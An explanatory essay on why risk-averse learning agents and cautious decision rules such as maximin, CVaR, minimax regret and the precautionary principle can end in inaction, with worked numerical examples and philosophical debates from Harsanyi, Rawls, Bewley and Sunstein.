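# Over-Caution and Inaction in Risk-Averse Learning Agents

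## Risk-averse objectives and four ways an agent ends up doing nothing

A risk-averse agent chooses mainly by how badly its options can turn out, and gives less weight to how well they do on average. Engineers build this caution into robots, driving software and trading programs because a good average can hide a rare catastrophe. A known side effect is that some of these agents do nothing useful. For example, a simulated robot wanders along the edge of its grid until time runs out, or never sets off for the goal. Philosophers have long argued over a similar effect in worst-case decision rules, and psychologists study something like it in anxious people who avoid harmless situations.

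Most of the technical work is in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning where an agent learns by trial and error. The agent, a robot or a piece of software, observes its situation, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward and a new situation. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. The return, R, is the total reward it collects over one run of the task. Many formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so rewards of r₁, r₂ and r₃ give a return of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃.

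At first the agent does not know what its actions lead to, so it has to explore by trying some whose results are uncertain. Exploration always takes time the agent could have spent on an action it already knows to be good, and where actions can do damage, the agent may lose far more. Mahajan and Seymour (2026) point out in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* that some mistakes, such as severe injury or death, prevent any further learning.

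### What the average hides

Most tasks involve chance, so the same policy gives different returns on different runs. To compare policies, a designer has to reduce each distribution of returns to a single number. The standard choice is the average, written E[R], and an agent that maximises it is risk-neutral.

The average weights each outcome only by its probability, so a policy can have the best average and still occasionally end in disaster. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, give the example of planning a surgical path to an organ, where the shortest route may run too close to an artery. In a driving simulation from *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), the car crashes in about 27% of drives on a short route across three hazardous cells, yet that route earns a better average reward than a longer,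 safe detour.

The following discussion uses an invented example in which an agent can either act or idle. Acting gives a reward of +10 with probability 0.99 and −100 with probability 0.01, while idling always gives 0. The average return from acting is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, so a risk-neutral agent acts. Over a thousand tries, it gains about 8,900 points in total, including about ten losses of 100.

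Whether the gains from acting justify ten disasters depends on whether −100 was the right penalty. With a penalty of −1,000, acting would average −0.1, and even a risk-neutral agent would do nothing. A designer could in principle get all the caution needed by setting the right penalty, but it is hard to set in advance, and a small error in it matters a good deal when disasters are rare. This is one reason to change the objective itself.

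### Three cautious objectives

Maximin is the simplest of the cautious rules: choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In symbols, the agent picks the policy π that achieves

max over π of (min R under π).

A maximin agent idles because the worst outcome of acting is −100 and the worst outcome of idling is 0. Its choice doesn't depend on the probability of the disaster, so it would idle even if that probability were one in a million.

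Maximin does not always lead to inaction, and sometimes it sacrifices very little average return. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, repeat an example by Matthias Heger in which one policy averages 311 + 2γ with a worst case of 44 + 2γ, and another averages 310 + 2γ with a worst case of 310 + 2γ. Maximin chooses the second, giving up one point of average return to gain 266 points in the worst case, a trade most people would accept. However, the same survey reports that Gaskett (2003) tested Heger's maximin learning method on a simulated cliff and found it extremely pessimistic.

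CVaR, short for conditional value at risk, lies between the average and the worst case. It is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes, so that α = 0.05 means the worst 5%. The measure comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) proposed it for choosing portfolios with a lower risk of high losses. Godbout and Durand write it for returns as

CVaRα(R) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u) du,

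where q(u) is the u-quantile, the smallest value that the return stays at or below with probability at least u. The integral describes a simple procedure. Line up the outcomes from worst to best, take the first α of the probability, and average over it. At α = 1 this gives the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks to 0 it approaches the worst case.

If the agent acts, the worst 5% of outcomes are the 1% that score −100 and another 4% that score +10, so their average is (0.01 × (−100) + 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = −12. Idling scores 0, so a CVaR agent at α = 0.05 idles. For any α of at least 0.01, the average for acting is 10 − 1.1/α, which is zero at α = 0.11. In the same environment, the agent therefore acts if the designer sets α above 0.11 and idles if the designer sets it below.

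Many papers define CVaR as the average of all returns at or below the α-quantile. This shortcut matches the exact definition when returns vary continuously, but not in the example. The 5% quantile of acting is +10 and no outcome exceeds +10, so the shortcut averages every outcome and gives 8.9, the plain mean, which gives the disaster no extra weight. *Tail Risk Optimization with Discrete Distributions* (Oliveira, 2026) works through a case with the same fault, in which the shortcut puts the average of the worst tenth of losses at 20 and the exact method puts it at 30. Like much writing on finance, the paper counts from the other end, so its level of 0.95 corresponds to α = 0.05 here.

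The remaining approach leaves the average return alone and adds a limit. The designer measures harm on a separate scale, as a cost C, and the agent solves

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where d is the most cost the designer will tolerate on average. This is constrained reinforcement learning. Mahajan and Seymour suggest a reason for keeping two scales: some harms trade off against reward, while others, such as severe tissue damage, are better treated as bounds that no reward can buy off.

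If each disaster in the example has a cost of 1, E[C] is the probability of disaster. The agent acts under a limit of d = 0.02 but has to idle under d = 0.005. If it can randomise, it could act half the time under the lower limit, which meets that limit exactly and earns 4.45 on average. The designer can also place the limit on the CVaR of the cost, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes as common practice in portfolio management. Averaged over the worst 5% of outcomes, the cost of acting is 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2, ten times the 0.02 limit that acting met when the limit was on E[C]. A risk-averse limit therefore allows fewer policies, and sometimes it allows only idling.

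### When idling carries a risk of its own

So far idling has been perfectly safe, and all three cautious objectives depend on that assumption, which is often false. A car that stops in a motorway lane avoids hitting the car ahead but can be hit from behind. Suppose idling now yields 0 with probability 0.98 and −100 with probability 0.02, while the outcomes of acting stay the same.

| Rule | Acting | Safe idling | Choice | Risky idling | Choice |
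|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 8.9 | 0 | act | −2 | act |
| Maximin | −100 | 0 | idle | −100 | tie |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | −12 | 0 | idle | −40 | act |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 4.5 | 0 | act | −10 | act |
| Chance of disaster at most 0.5% | 1% | 0% | idle | 2% | neither allowed |

The maximin agent is now indifferent, although idling is twice as likely to end in disaster and offers no gain. The CVaR agent with α = 0.05, which idled before, now acts, because the worst 5% of idling outcomes consists of 2 percentage points at −100 and 3 at 0, an average of −40. Its earlier inaction came as much from the assumption that idling was harmless as from its aversion to risk. At any α of 0.01 or less, however, both options score −100 and the CVaR agent is also indifferent.

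### Four kinds of paralysis

An observer can learn very little about why an agent is inactive just by watching it. The word "paralysis" covers at least four situations, and a fix for one can be useless or harmful in another.

Sometimes the objective ranks idling above acting. With safe idling and α = 0.05, idling scores 0 and acting scores −12, and more training won't change that. *Time-Inhomogeneous Volatility Aversion for Financial Applications of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example in a grid world. The agent loses 1 point per step, earns 35 for reaching a green cell, and has to avoid red cells while random noise disturbs its moves. The objective subtracts a penalty for volatility, meaning swings in reward around a target. A sufficiently risk-averse agent should then stay near the edge for all 35 steps, which usually brings a return of −35. At intermediate levels of risk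 aversion, an agent close to the goal delays collecting its 35 points, which is hard to defend as caution. It delays because the objective penalizes unexpectedly high rewards as heavily as unexpectedly low ones.

Showing that the objective ranks idleness best requires computing its value for the idle policy and for the best active policy, using the true probabilities. The remedy is then to change the objective by raising α, loosening the limit, or adding a penalty for doing nothing. In the example, a penalty of more than 12 points per idle run makes the CVaR agent act. A change may not be needed, since some people would endorse the idle choice if −100 stands for a death.

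In other cases, acting scores higher than idling under the objective, but training still ends in idleness. With α at 0.2 and safe idling, acting scores 4.5 and idling scores 0. An agent might start with a one-half probability of acting and learn by adjusting that probability in small steps. The worst fifth of its returns then consists of a few disasters and many zeros, and CVaR ignores the +10s because they all lie above that fifth. Acting slightly more often adds disasters to the worst fifth but no successes, so the score falls and the agent learns to act less. The score starts to rise with more frequent acting only once the agent acts more than about 81% of the time, and it passes zero at about 90%. A learner that begins below 81% therefore slides down to idling and stays there.

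Finding a better policy that scores higher on the same objective supports this diagnosis, and the remedy is then to fix the training while keeping the objective. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) prove in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner can stall in this way. They overcome the problem by starting with risk-neutral training and gradually tightening α.

An agent may also have no acceptable option, or no way to tell its options apart. When idling is also risky, maximin scores both acting and idling at −100. A 0.5% limit on the probability of disaster rules out acting (1%), idling (2%) and any random mix of the two. The agent's choice then depends on details outside the objective, such as which action comes first in a list or how the software handles a limit that nothing satisfies. If the programmer has made stopping the fallback, the agent stops, and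 an observer may mistake this default for a cautious judgement. An observer would need to see the score of every option, not just the choice, to tell the difference. More training data would not break the tie. A rule that takes probabilities into account would, as would one that picks the smallest violation when every option breaks the limit. Both rules lead to acting in this example. Decision theorists have proposed similar repairs to maximin.

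Finally, the agent may stop exploring and never find out that acting is worthwhile. Suppose it maximises the average but does not know the probability of disaster, so it assumes the largest probability that would still give a record like its own a 5% chance of occurring. With no attempts on record, that probability is 100%. The agent scores acting at −100, idles, and gathers no data about acting, so its estimate never improves. Twenty attempts without a disaster would lower the assumed probability to 13.9% and raise the score of acting to −5.3. The score turns positive after 32 clean attempts. If the true risk is 1%, 32 attempts would earn about 285 points on average, with a little over a one-in-four chance of at least one disaster.

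Here the agent lacks experience, though its objective is sound and its learning rule may be too. An experimenter can test for this by giving the agent the missing data and seeing whether it starts to act. The agent that idles because CVaR at α = 0.05 ranks idling best would still idle. The remedy is to collect data in a controlled way, for instance by using a less cautious policy during training than the one intended for later use.

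A cautious objective can cause this kind of paralysis by itself, since, as García and Fernández note, changing what an agent optimises also changes how it explores. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simulated maze with a short path that a guard may block and a longer, safe one. When the guard appears rarely enough, the risk-averse agent may take neither path. The paper's explanation is that the agent explores too conservatively because it overestimates the cost of the long path. Mahajan and Seymour see a general trade-off behind such results and cite recent theoretical work in which stricter safety limits inevitably slow the learning of reward.

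Pessimism about the unknown can still be useful, as it was in the driving simulation, where the cars planned from a fixed set of records and could not collect more. An agent that relied on its best estimate of the crash risk took the dangerous shortcut when the records held too few visits to the hazardous cells. The agent that allowed for the whole range of risks consistent with the data stayed safe throughout. Its caution slowed it down but did not stop it from reaching the target, because a detour was available.

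## The argument that maximin paralyses choice, and repairs to the rule

An agent that knows the odds and still follows maximin discards information. The rule was first used for choices in which the odds are unknown. Decision theorists speak of risk when a chooser knows the probability of each outcome, and of uncertainty when the chooser knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. The statistician Abraham Wald, whose *Statistical Decision Functions* appeared in 1950, applied maximin to choices under uncertainty. The rule needs only a ranking of the outcomes from worst to best, without probabilities or numerical values.

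The economist John Harsanyi writes in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975) that maximin and related rules were the prevailing answer to uncertainty for about ten years from the mid-1940s. Theorists then noticed that these rules often gave advice nobody would accept, and most switched to expected utility. Under expected utility, the chooser estimates a probability for every outcome, however roughly, and picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by those probabilities. Utility is a number for how much the chooser values an outcome.

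John Rawls revived maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people agreeing on the basic institutions of their society without knowing what place in it they would have, and argued that they would judge each arrangement by its worst-off member. He thought the rule plausible when the chooser cannot reliably estimate probabilities, cares little for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. He did not recommend it for choices in general. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* adds Gardiner's (2006) condition that the outcomes considered be realistic, and gives his example of a sensible use, buying insurance. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005), in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle — and Managing Fear*, defends maximin for catastrophes to which nobody can assign a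 probability, although he objects to the precautionary principle because precautions carry risks too.

### Harsanyi's critique and Rawls's reply

Harsanyi's main example is a New Yorker with two job offers. One job is tedious, badly paid and in New York. The other is interesting, well paid and in Chicago, but taking it means flying there the next day, and the plane might crash. Maximin requires taking the New York job because its worst outcome is a poor job rather than death, no matter how unlikely a crash is or how good the Chicago job is. Harsanyi calls this highly irrational. He argues that maximin violates a continuity requirement that behaviour should not depend wholly on an unlikely misfortune regardless of how unlikely it is. He adds that anyone who took maximin seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

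Rawls's conditions seem to rule this example out. Airlines' safety records give a fair idea of the chance of a crash, and the New Yorker cares a great deal about the better job. Harsanyi replies that the conditions add nothing. Where maximin gives reasonable advice, he argues, expected utility gives the same advice or advice nearly as good, and where the two clearly diverge, expected utility is always the reasonable one. He supports this with cases but no proof, so one convincing counterexample would refute it.

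Harsanyi also denies that maximin lets anyone avoid probabilities. Suppose someone can choose between $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses. If they bet on a win, they are acting as if a win were at least as likely as a loss. Similarly, he says, someone who follows maximin is acting as if the worst outcome had a probability of one, or nearly one, and must justify that estimate like any other.

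Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, responds that the maximin criterion of fairness and the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and he defends the criterion with reasons that don't depend on the rule. In one of Harsanyi's moral counterexamples to the criterion, a doctor has a single dose of antibiotic for two pneumonia patients, one otherwise healthy and one dying of cancer, and priority for the worst-off gives it to the dying patient. Rawls's answer, which Harsanyi quotes in a postscript, is that "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle" and was never meant to tell a doctor how to treat patients. Harsanyi replies that the same question arises when a country allocates its medical staff, and that nobody has named a number of people at which moral principles change. This dispute is about justice, and Rawls's response settles little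 about individual choice because his defence of the criterion doesn't depend on the rule that the New Yorker was following.

### Timid advice and no advice

Critics who say that maximin paralyses people often confuse two objections. The first is that maximin recommends timid acts, such as turning down the Chicago job, and the second is that it recommends nothing, because every option could end in the same disaster. These cannot both be true of the same choice, because maximin recommends an act only if its worst case is better than every other option's. If several options tie for the best worst case, maximin does not choose between them.

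Harsanyi's flight example belongs to the first kind only because he assumes, in passing, that the New Yorker has no chance of dying soon from anything but a plane crash. Without that assumption, the worst outcome of the New York job is also death, so maximin ranks the two offers equally. Read strictly, maximin also ranks crossing a street equally with staying home, because a person can die at home too.

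An invented example illustrates both charges. Someone can go out or stay at home. Going out yields 10 on a normal day and −100 if there is a road accident. Staying yields 0 on a normal day and −100 if the home burns down. A fire hurts only someone at home, and a road accident hurts only someone who is out. The lower half of the table shows regret, which is the difference between what an option yields and the most that any option would have yielded in the same circumstances.

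| | Normal day | Road accident | Fire at home | Worst figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going, payoff | 10 | −100 | 10 | −100 |
| Staying, payoff | 0 | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Going, regret | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Staying, regret | 10 | 0 | 110 | 110 |

The worst outcome of going is an accident and the worst outcome of staying is a fire. Both score −100, so maximin ties. If someone deletes the fire column as far-fetched, the worst outcome of staying rises to 0 and maximin selects staying. If they delete the accident and keep the fire, it selects going. The choice depends on which circumstances are listed, and maximin provides no way to decide that.

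Small changes in the numbers also break the tie. If a fire counted as a loss of 99 instead of 100, the maximin choice would be to stay, and if it counted as 101, the choice would be to go. Exact ties are common only where the scale has a lowest possible value, as when a chooser treats death as the worst outcome or an engineer gives every crash the same penalty. Planning over many steps makes ties more common, since a long enough run of bad luck can lead from almost any choice to that lowest value.

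Harsanyi's remark about hidden probabilities implies that an agent following maximin treats the accident as certain when it judges going and the fire as certain when it judges staying. No single set of probabilities fits both judgements.

### Leximin: compare the next-worst outcomes

The smallest repair changes maximin only when options tie on their worst outcomes. Leximin, short for lexicographic maximin, then compares the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on until two options differ. Rawls's own theory uses this idea to rank societies. As Shenoy and Martin describe it, if the worst-off people in two societies fare equally well, the comparison moves to the second worst-off, and so on up to the best-off. In the table, the outcomes of going, from worst to best, are −100, 10, 10, and those of staying are −100, 0, 0. The worst outcomes tie and the second-worst outcome is better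 for going, so leximin chooses going.

Leximin also fixes a flaw in maximin, which can rank an option equal to a worse one. Suppose a fire would cause a loss of 100 whether or not anyone was at home, and the road held no danger. The payoffs would then be 10, 10 and −100 for going and 0, 0 and −100 for staying. Going is never worse and usually better, but maximin ranks the two equally because their worst payoffs are the same. Leximin always prefers an option that is at least as good as another in every circumstance and better in at least one, so it chooses going.

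Leximin does not correct maximin's timidity, however. Wherever maximin ranks one option above another, leximin does too, so the New Yorker still turns down Chicago and the agent in the table still stays at home once someone deletes the fire. Its rankings also depend on how finely the chooser divides up the circumstances. If the road accident becomes two entries, a collision with a car and a collision with a lorry, going's outcomes are −100, −100, 10 and 10, staying's are −100, 0, 0 and 0, and leximin now ranks staying higher, although nothing about the roads has changed. Counting each distinct payoff only once would repair this case, but if the collision with the car had a payoff of −99, the two entries would be distinct and the problem would return.

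### Minimax regret: count what caution gives up

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the table, the largest regret is 100 for going and 110 for staying, so the agent goes. The rule treats a lost opportunity as a loss, so staying at home on a normal day has a regret of 10. It therefore addresses over-caution more directly than leximin, which does not include what an idle agent has missed.

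The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through an example from Hansson (1997) in which maximin and minimax regret lead to different choices. A lake seems to be dying and could be treated with iron acetate. Scientists disagree about whether the lake will survive only if treated, recover anyway, or die regardless. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the treatment's harm to animals that drink the water as −5. Treatment therefore gives −5, −5 or −17 under the three opinions, and doing nothing gives −12, 0 or −12. Maximin favours doing nothing, because its worst outcome is −12 rather than −17. Minimax regret favours treatment, because its largest regret is 5 rather than 7. Chisholm and Clarke (1993) prefer regret for environmental policy because it gives weight to forgone benefits, while Hansson thinks the precautionary choice is to avoid the worst case by leaving the lake alone. If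 the three opinions are equally likely, doing nothing averages −8 and treatment −9, so in this example maximin's inaction isn't clearly a mistake.

The regret rule needs numerical values for outcomes because it subtracts one from another, whereas maximin needs only a ranking. It still leads to overly cautious choices when the disaster is bad enough. With the fire removed from the example, the largest regret is 100 for going and 10 for staying, so the agent stays. The New Yorker refuses Chicago whenever the difference in value between the poor job and dying is greater than the difference between the good job and the poor one, however unlikely a crash is.

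Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change which option the rule picks. Suppose the person in the table could also stay at home and bet heavily on a road accident, which would pay 20 if there is one, −150 on a normal day and −250 in a fire. The best payoff in the accident column rises from 0 to 20, which raises going's largest regret to 120. Staying's largest regret remains 110 and the bet's is 260, so the person now stays at home.

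### The Hurwicz rule: weigh the best against the worst

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that scores each option by a mixture of its best and worst outcomes. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces it to a series of short notes he wrote for the Cowles Commission, an economics research body. With a weight w between 0 and 1, the score is

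w × (best outcome) + (1 − w) × (worst outcome).

Lecture slides from TU Delft (2010) call this weight a coefficient of optimism. At w = 0 the rule is maximin. In the table, going scores 110w − 100 and staying scores 100w − 100, so the agent goes whenever w is above 0. If the fire is removed from the table, staying scores 0, and the agent goes only if w is above 10/11 (about 0.91).

The legal scholar Daniel Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, makes a practical case for a close relative of this rule. He applies the weighting to the expected results of rival models and puts the weight α on the worst, so that α = 1 gives the purely pessimistic rule. If one model predicts $1 billion of harm and another $10 billion, a weight of 0.7 on the worse gives $7.3 billion, leaving aside any further aversion to risk. The method requires three judgements: the best outcome plausible enough to consider, the worst,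 and how optimistic to be between them. Farber argues that officials and the public can follow these, whereas expert calculations often hide such judgements.

Evidence about the world cannot determine the weight, though, and the rule uses only an option's best and worst payoffs. An option that pays 10 in one circumstance out of a hundred and −100 in the rest therefore scores the same as one that pays −100 in one and 10 in the rest. If staying at home offered some remote chance of a payoff of 10, perhaps from an unexpected visitor, both options would have the same best and worst outcomes, and the rule would again produce a tie, whatever the value of w. In *Games Against Nature*, the mathematician John Milnor (1951) studied rules of this family through axioms, which are formal properties that a rule might be expected to satisfy.

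### Leaving out the far-fetched

Many people first respond to Harsanyi's New Yorker example by saying that a plane crash is too unlikely to consider. Gardiner builds this response into the rule by requiring that outcomes be realistic, and Farber does so by asking which worst case is plausible enough to consider. Once such unlikely outcomes are excluded, maximin chooses Chicago and permits crossing streets, which is close to how most people behave.

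It is hard to decide where to set the threshold. Suppose the road accident has a probability of 2% and the fire 0.1%. A threshold of 1% removes the fire but keeps the accident, so maximin favours staying, even though going averages 7.8 and staying −0.1. A threshold of 5% removes both, so maximin favours going. The result also depends on how outcomes are divided. If the accident is split into four, one for each stretch of road, at 0.5% each, the 1% threshold removes it as well. Ignoring small risks is also a problem when they are repeated, since a 0.5% risk per trip amounts to about a 63% chance of at least one accident over 200 trips. Finally, a threshold needs rough probabilities, which maximin was supposed to do without.

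In *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, Bewley (2002) gives a case in which ignoring an event is a mistake however unlikely it is. Someone borrows against a later income of 3 or 5 and puts the chance of the low income anywhere between 1/6 and 1/3. An insurer might later offer cover against the low income, but probably won't. If the person ignores that possibility, no other plan is better than borrowing 2 for every probability in the range. Once they include it, borrowing slightly more, and buying a little cover if the insurer offers it, is better for every probability. This happens because borrowing 2 is optimal at the edge of the range, where the chance of the low income is exactly 1/3. Bewley notes that if the person had planned around a smaller chance of the low income, ignoring a sufficiently unlikely offer would have been rational.

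### Maxmin expected utility: the lowest average over a range of probabilities

Leximin, regret and the Hurwicz rule use no probabilities, while expected utility requires exactly one for each event. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for a rule between the two, called maxmin expected utility. The chooser considers every probability distribution that seems credible, calculates each option's expected utility under each distribution, and picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.

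In the going-and-staying example, suppose the accident's probability lies between 0 and 0.02 and the fire's between 0 and 0.03. The lowest expected value is 10 − 110 × 0.02 = 7.8 for going and −100 × 0.03 = −3 for staying, so the agent goes. Removing the fire from the list raises staying only to 0, and the agent still goes, whereas leximin, regret and the Hurwicz rule with w below 0.91 all switch to staying. Because a far-fetched event has a very low probability in this calculation, it matters much less whether the event is on the list. The New Yorker can also take the Chicago job, provided that the highest credible chance of a crash is low enough.

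Daniel Ellsberg's urn problem gives another reason to prefer maxmin expected utility. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The *Abstract of Risk, Ambiguity, and The Savage Axioms* reports that people usually prefer a $100 bet on red to one on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". Maximin, leximin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule rank the bets in each pair equally, because both win on the same number of colours. Maxmin expected utility matches people's usual choices. A bet on red is worth $33 on average, while a bet on black could be worth nothing. A bet on "black or yellow" is worth $67 on average, while one on "red or yellow" could be worth as little as $33. Bewley counts this agreement as an advantage of the rule.

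CVaR belongs to the same family. At risk level α, it equals the lowest expected value over all distributions that multiply no outcome's probability by more than 1/α. The agent that idled at α = 0.05 because acting scored −12 was in effect using the harshest of these distributions, which raises the chance of its 100-point loss from 1% to 20%. Rules in this family can therefore still produce timid choices, and more so the wider the range of probabilities they allow.

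The choice therefore depends on the ranges of probability the chooser considers credible. With the fire's range unchanged, going scores better than staying as long as the accident's highest credible probability is below about 0.118. If both probabilities can run from 0 to 1, each option scores −100 and they tie, as they do under maximin. The rule includes no method for setting the ranges, and someone with very little evidence may have to leave them wide.

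### Bewley's inertia: paralysis or a reasonable default

In Bewley's theory, a person prefers one option to another only if its expected utility is higher under every probability in a range. If one option is better under some of these probabilities and worse under others, the person has no preference between the two, which economists call incomplete preferences. Bewley also assumes what he calls inertia, which means that a person keeps to the status quo, or existing plan, unless they prefer an alternative.

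With the accident capped at 0.02 and the fire at 0.03, this person goes out, because going is better by at least 7.8 under every probability in the range. The advantage of going is 10 − 110p + 100f, where p is the probability of the accident and f that of the fire. If p could be as high as 0.15 and f as high as 0.10, the advantage would run from −6.5 to 20. Neither option would then be preferred, and the person would stay wherever they already were, at home or out. Maxmin expected utility would choose going out in either case, since the lowest expected utility of going is −6.5 and that of staying is −10.

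Inertia is thus different from timidity, because it does not favour the option that looks safer. It would keep a driver on the motorway just as it would keep a pedestrian indoors, so whether it leads to idleness depends on what the person was already doing.

Bewley says that inertia is consistent with rationality but not required by it, so a person who switched between two incomparable options would be no less rational. Inertia saves people from constantly revising their plans, and it protects them from a money pump, in which someone with circular choices pays a little at each switch and ends up where they started. Bewley developed the theory to explain economic behaviour such as rigid wages and the scarcity of some kinds of insurance. Under the theory, people who think an event's probability lies between 1% and 3% will pay less than 1 cent for a contract worth $1 if the event happens, and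 will ask more than 3 cents to sell one. He cites experiments by Einhorn and Hogarth (1985) that tend to confirm this gap between buying and selling prices, but he doesn't claim that the theory as a whole has been tested.

The strongest objection is that someone who refuses uncertain bets one at a time can miss a guaranteed gain. Suppose they think an event's probability is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 and get a surprise offer of a bet that pays 15 if the event happens and loses 10 if it doesn't. The expected value ranges from −5 to 10, so they refuse. They then get a surprise offer of the same bet with the outcomes swapped, and refuse that too. Accepting both would have guaranteed a gain of 5. An agent using maxmin expected utility would make the same mistake if it judged each bet on its own. Bewley acknowledges that inertia can conflict with choosing a plan that no other plan beats, and he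 proves that the two are compatible if, among other conditions, the outcomes of successive offers are independent of one another. Here they aren't, because both bets are on the same event.

Inertia is easiest to defend for a single decision, when the existing plan is tolerable and there really is so little evidence, but harder to defend when refusing to act also prevents the agent from gathering more, as with an agent that never acts and so never learns the odds of disaster.

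## The precautionary principle and the risks of doing nothing

Governments also need a default, like the status quo in Bewley's theory, for new chemicals, drugs and technologies whose effects are still uncertain. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for choosing that default. It took hold in German environmental policy in the mid-1970s, and by 2003 at least fourteen international documents contained versions of it.

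Versions of the precautionary principle differ greatly in strength. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This rules out one reason for delay but requires little else. Under the stricter final declaration of the First European Seas at Risk Conference, if the worst case for an activity is serious enough, even a small doubt about its safety is enough to stop it.

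### A rule that forbids every option

A well-known objection to the strong versions is that they permit nothing at all. In his 2003 law review article *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein takes the strong principle to mean that regulators must act against any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. A risk has to be scientifically plausible to count, but the threshold is low. Sunstein argues that regulation also creates risks, which usually meet the same threshold. The principle therefore forbids leaving an activity alone, regulating it, and every compromise between the two, so he complains that it "leads in no direction at all".

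Regulation can do harm by taking away a benefit. Long testing before a drug goes on sale protects patients from unsafe medicines but delays medicines that would have saved some patients. Regulation can also push people towards a substitute with its own dangers. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to ban asbestos, a court noted that many of the likely replacements were known to cause cancer. And costly regulation can make people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy.

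Sunstein's most detailed case is arsenic in American drinking water. Officials were deciding whether to lower the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10, which would save an estimated 5 to 112 lives a year and cost over $200 million a year. The head of the EPA warned that the cost of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close, leaving people to dig wells with even worse water. Researchers have estimated how much regulatory spending leads to one extra death through lost income. Their figures, which other researchers dispute, include $7.25 million and $15 million, and Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, adds one of $50 million. At those rates, spending $200 million would lead to about 28, 13 or 4 deaths. A rule against every plausible risk of death would therefore forbid both keeping the old limit, which might kill up to 112 people a year, and adopting the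 new one, which might kill up to 28, plus anyone harmed by well water.

Sunstein doesn't endorse any of these rates. He needs only to show that reasonable people believe in some such effect, because the strong principle requires no better evidence than that. His second premise is therefore easy to satisfy, and defenders of the strong principle would find it hard to reject without also raising the standard of evidence for the risks the principle was meant to prevent.

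The argument works against rules that check each option against a fixed standard, but it does not show that the options are equally bad. Comparing the arsenic figures can still lead to a decision. The worst cases, 112 deaths against 28, favour the lower limit. But if the limit would save only 5 lives, it does net harm at two of the three rates.

### Why the principle seems to give guidance

Regulators who invoke the precautionary principle do reach decisions. Sunstein argues that they can because they apply it only to the risks they notice, and he suggests several psychological reasons why they overlook others.

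Loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one likes an equal gain, is the reason most directly related to inaction. People see harm from a new drug as a loss and the lives it would have saved as a forgone gain, so they give those lives less weight. Many people also believe that nature is basically benign, which makes leaving things alone look safe. Vivid risks get more attention than dull ones, so the public worries more about air travel than about heat waves. People may also react to how bad an outcome would be and neglect how unlikely it is. Sunstein writes that during the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, some people took precautions that involved extra driving and probably increased their overall risk. People who concentrate on one problem also tend to miss the wider effects of solving it.

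If the precautionary principle's recommendations depend mostly on which risks people choose to notice, countries that endorse it are likely to apply it to different risks. Sunstein cites a comparison by Jonathan Wiener and Michael Rogers that fits this prediction. Europe has been more cautious about hormones in beef, and the United States more cautious about mad cow disease in beef and blood donations, with neither more precautionary overall. But differences in evidence or lobbying could produce the same pattern. Sunstein notes, for example, that European farmers invoke precaution to hold back American competitors who grow genetically modified crops.

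### Narrower versions of the principle

Defenders reply that hardly anyone holds the principle in the form Sunstein attacks. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall (2011) finds that Sunstein's argument assumes, without saying so, that any risk at all triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and of not acting are usually about equal.

The complaint about the trigger is fair, since most formulations mention serious harm. The Wingspread statement, which Sunstein treats as a strong version, also calls for examining all the alternatives, "including no action". But limiting the principle to severe harm doesn't remove the problem. A ban on nuclear power prevents reactor accidents, but it may also lead to more coal burning and so more global warming, and accidents and warming could both be catastrophic.

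The argument doesn't depend on the assumption of equal risks, since the strong rule forbids any option above the threshold, even if another option is far worse. The assumption would matter for a rule that compared risks. Defenders cite a collection of case studies by Poul Harremoës and colleagues as evidence that the harms of regulating and not regulating are seldom equal. But the collection documents cases in which governments responded too slowly, such as asbestos and sulphur dioxide, so we can't tell from it how often they responded too strongly.

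Gardiner's version avoids the contradiction by applying only under conditions like those Rawls set for maximin. One is that the cautious option must guarantee an acceptable minimum. If a new product might cause a catastrophe and doing without it would mean losing only some convenience, Gardiner's principle rules the product out. If every option might end in catastrophe, as in the nuclear case, the conditions aren't met and the principle doesn't apply.

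That is better than contradictory advice, but it leaves the difficult cases unresolved. Gardiner thinks that his principle suits climate change, and that people who disagree about climate precautions are really disagreeing about whether its conditions hold, such as which outcomes are unacceptable. Someone who believed that deep emissions cuts could impoverish millions would deny that they guarantee an acceptable minimum. People therefore have to settle how risky the cautious option is before they can apply the principle.

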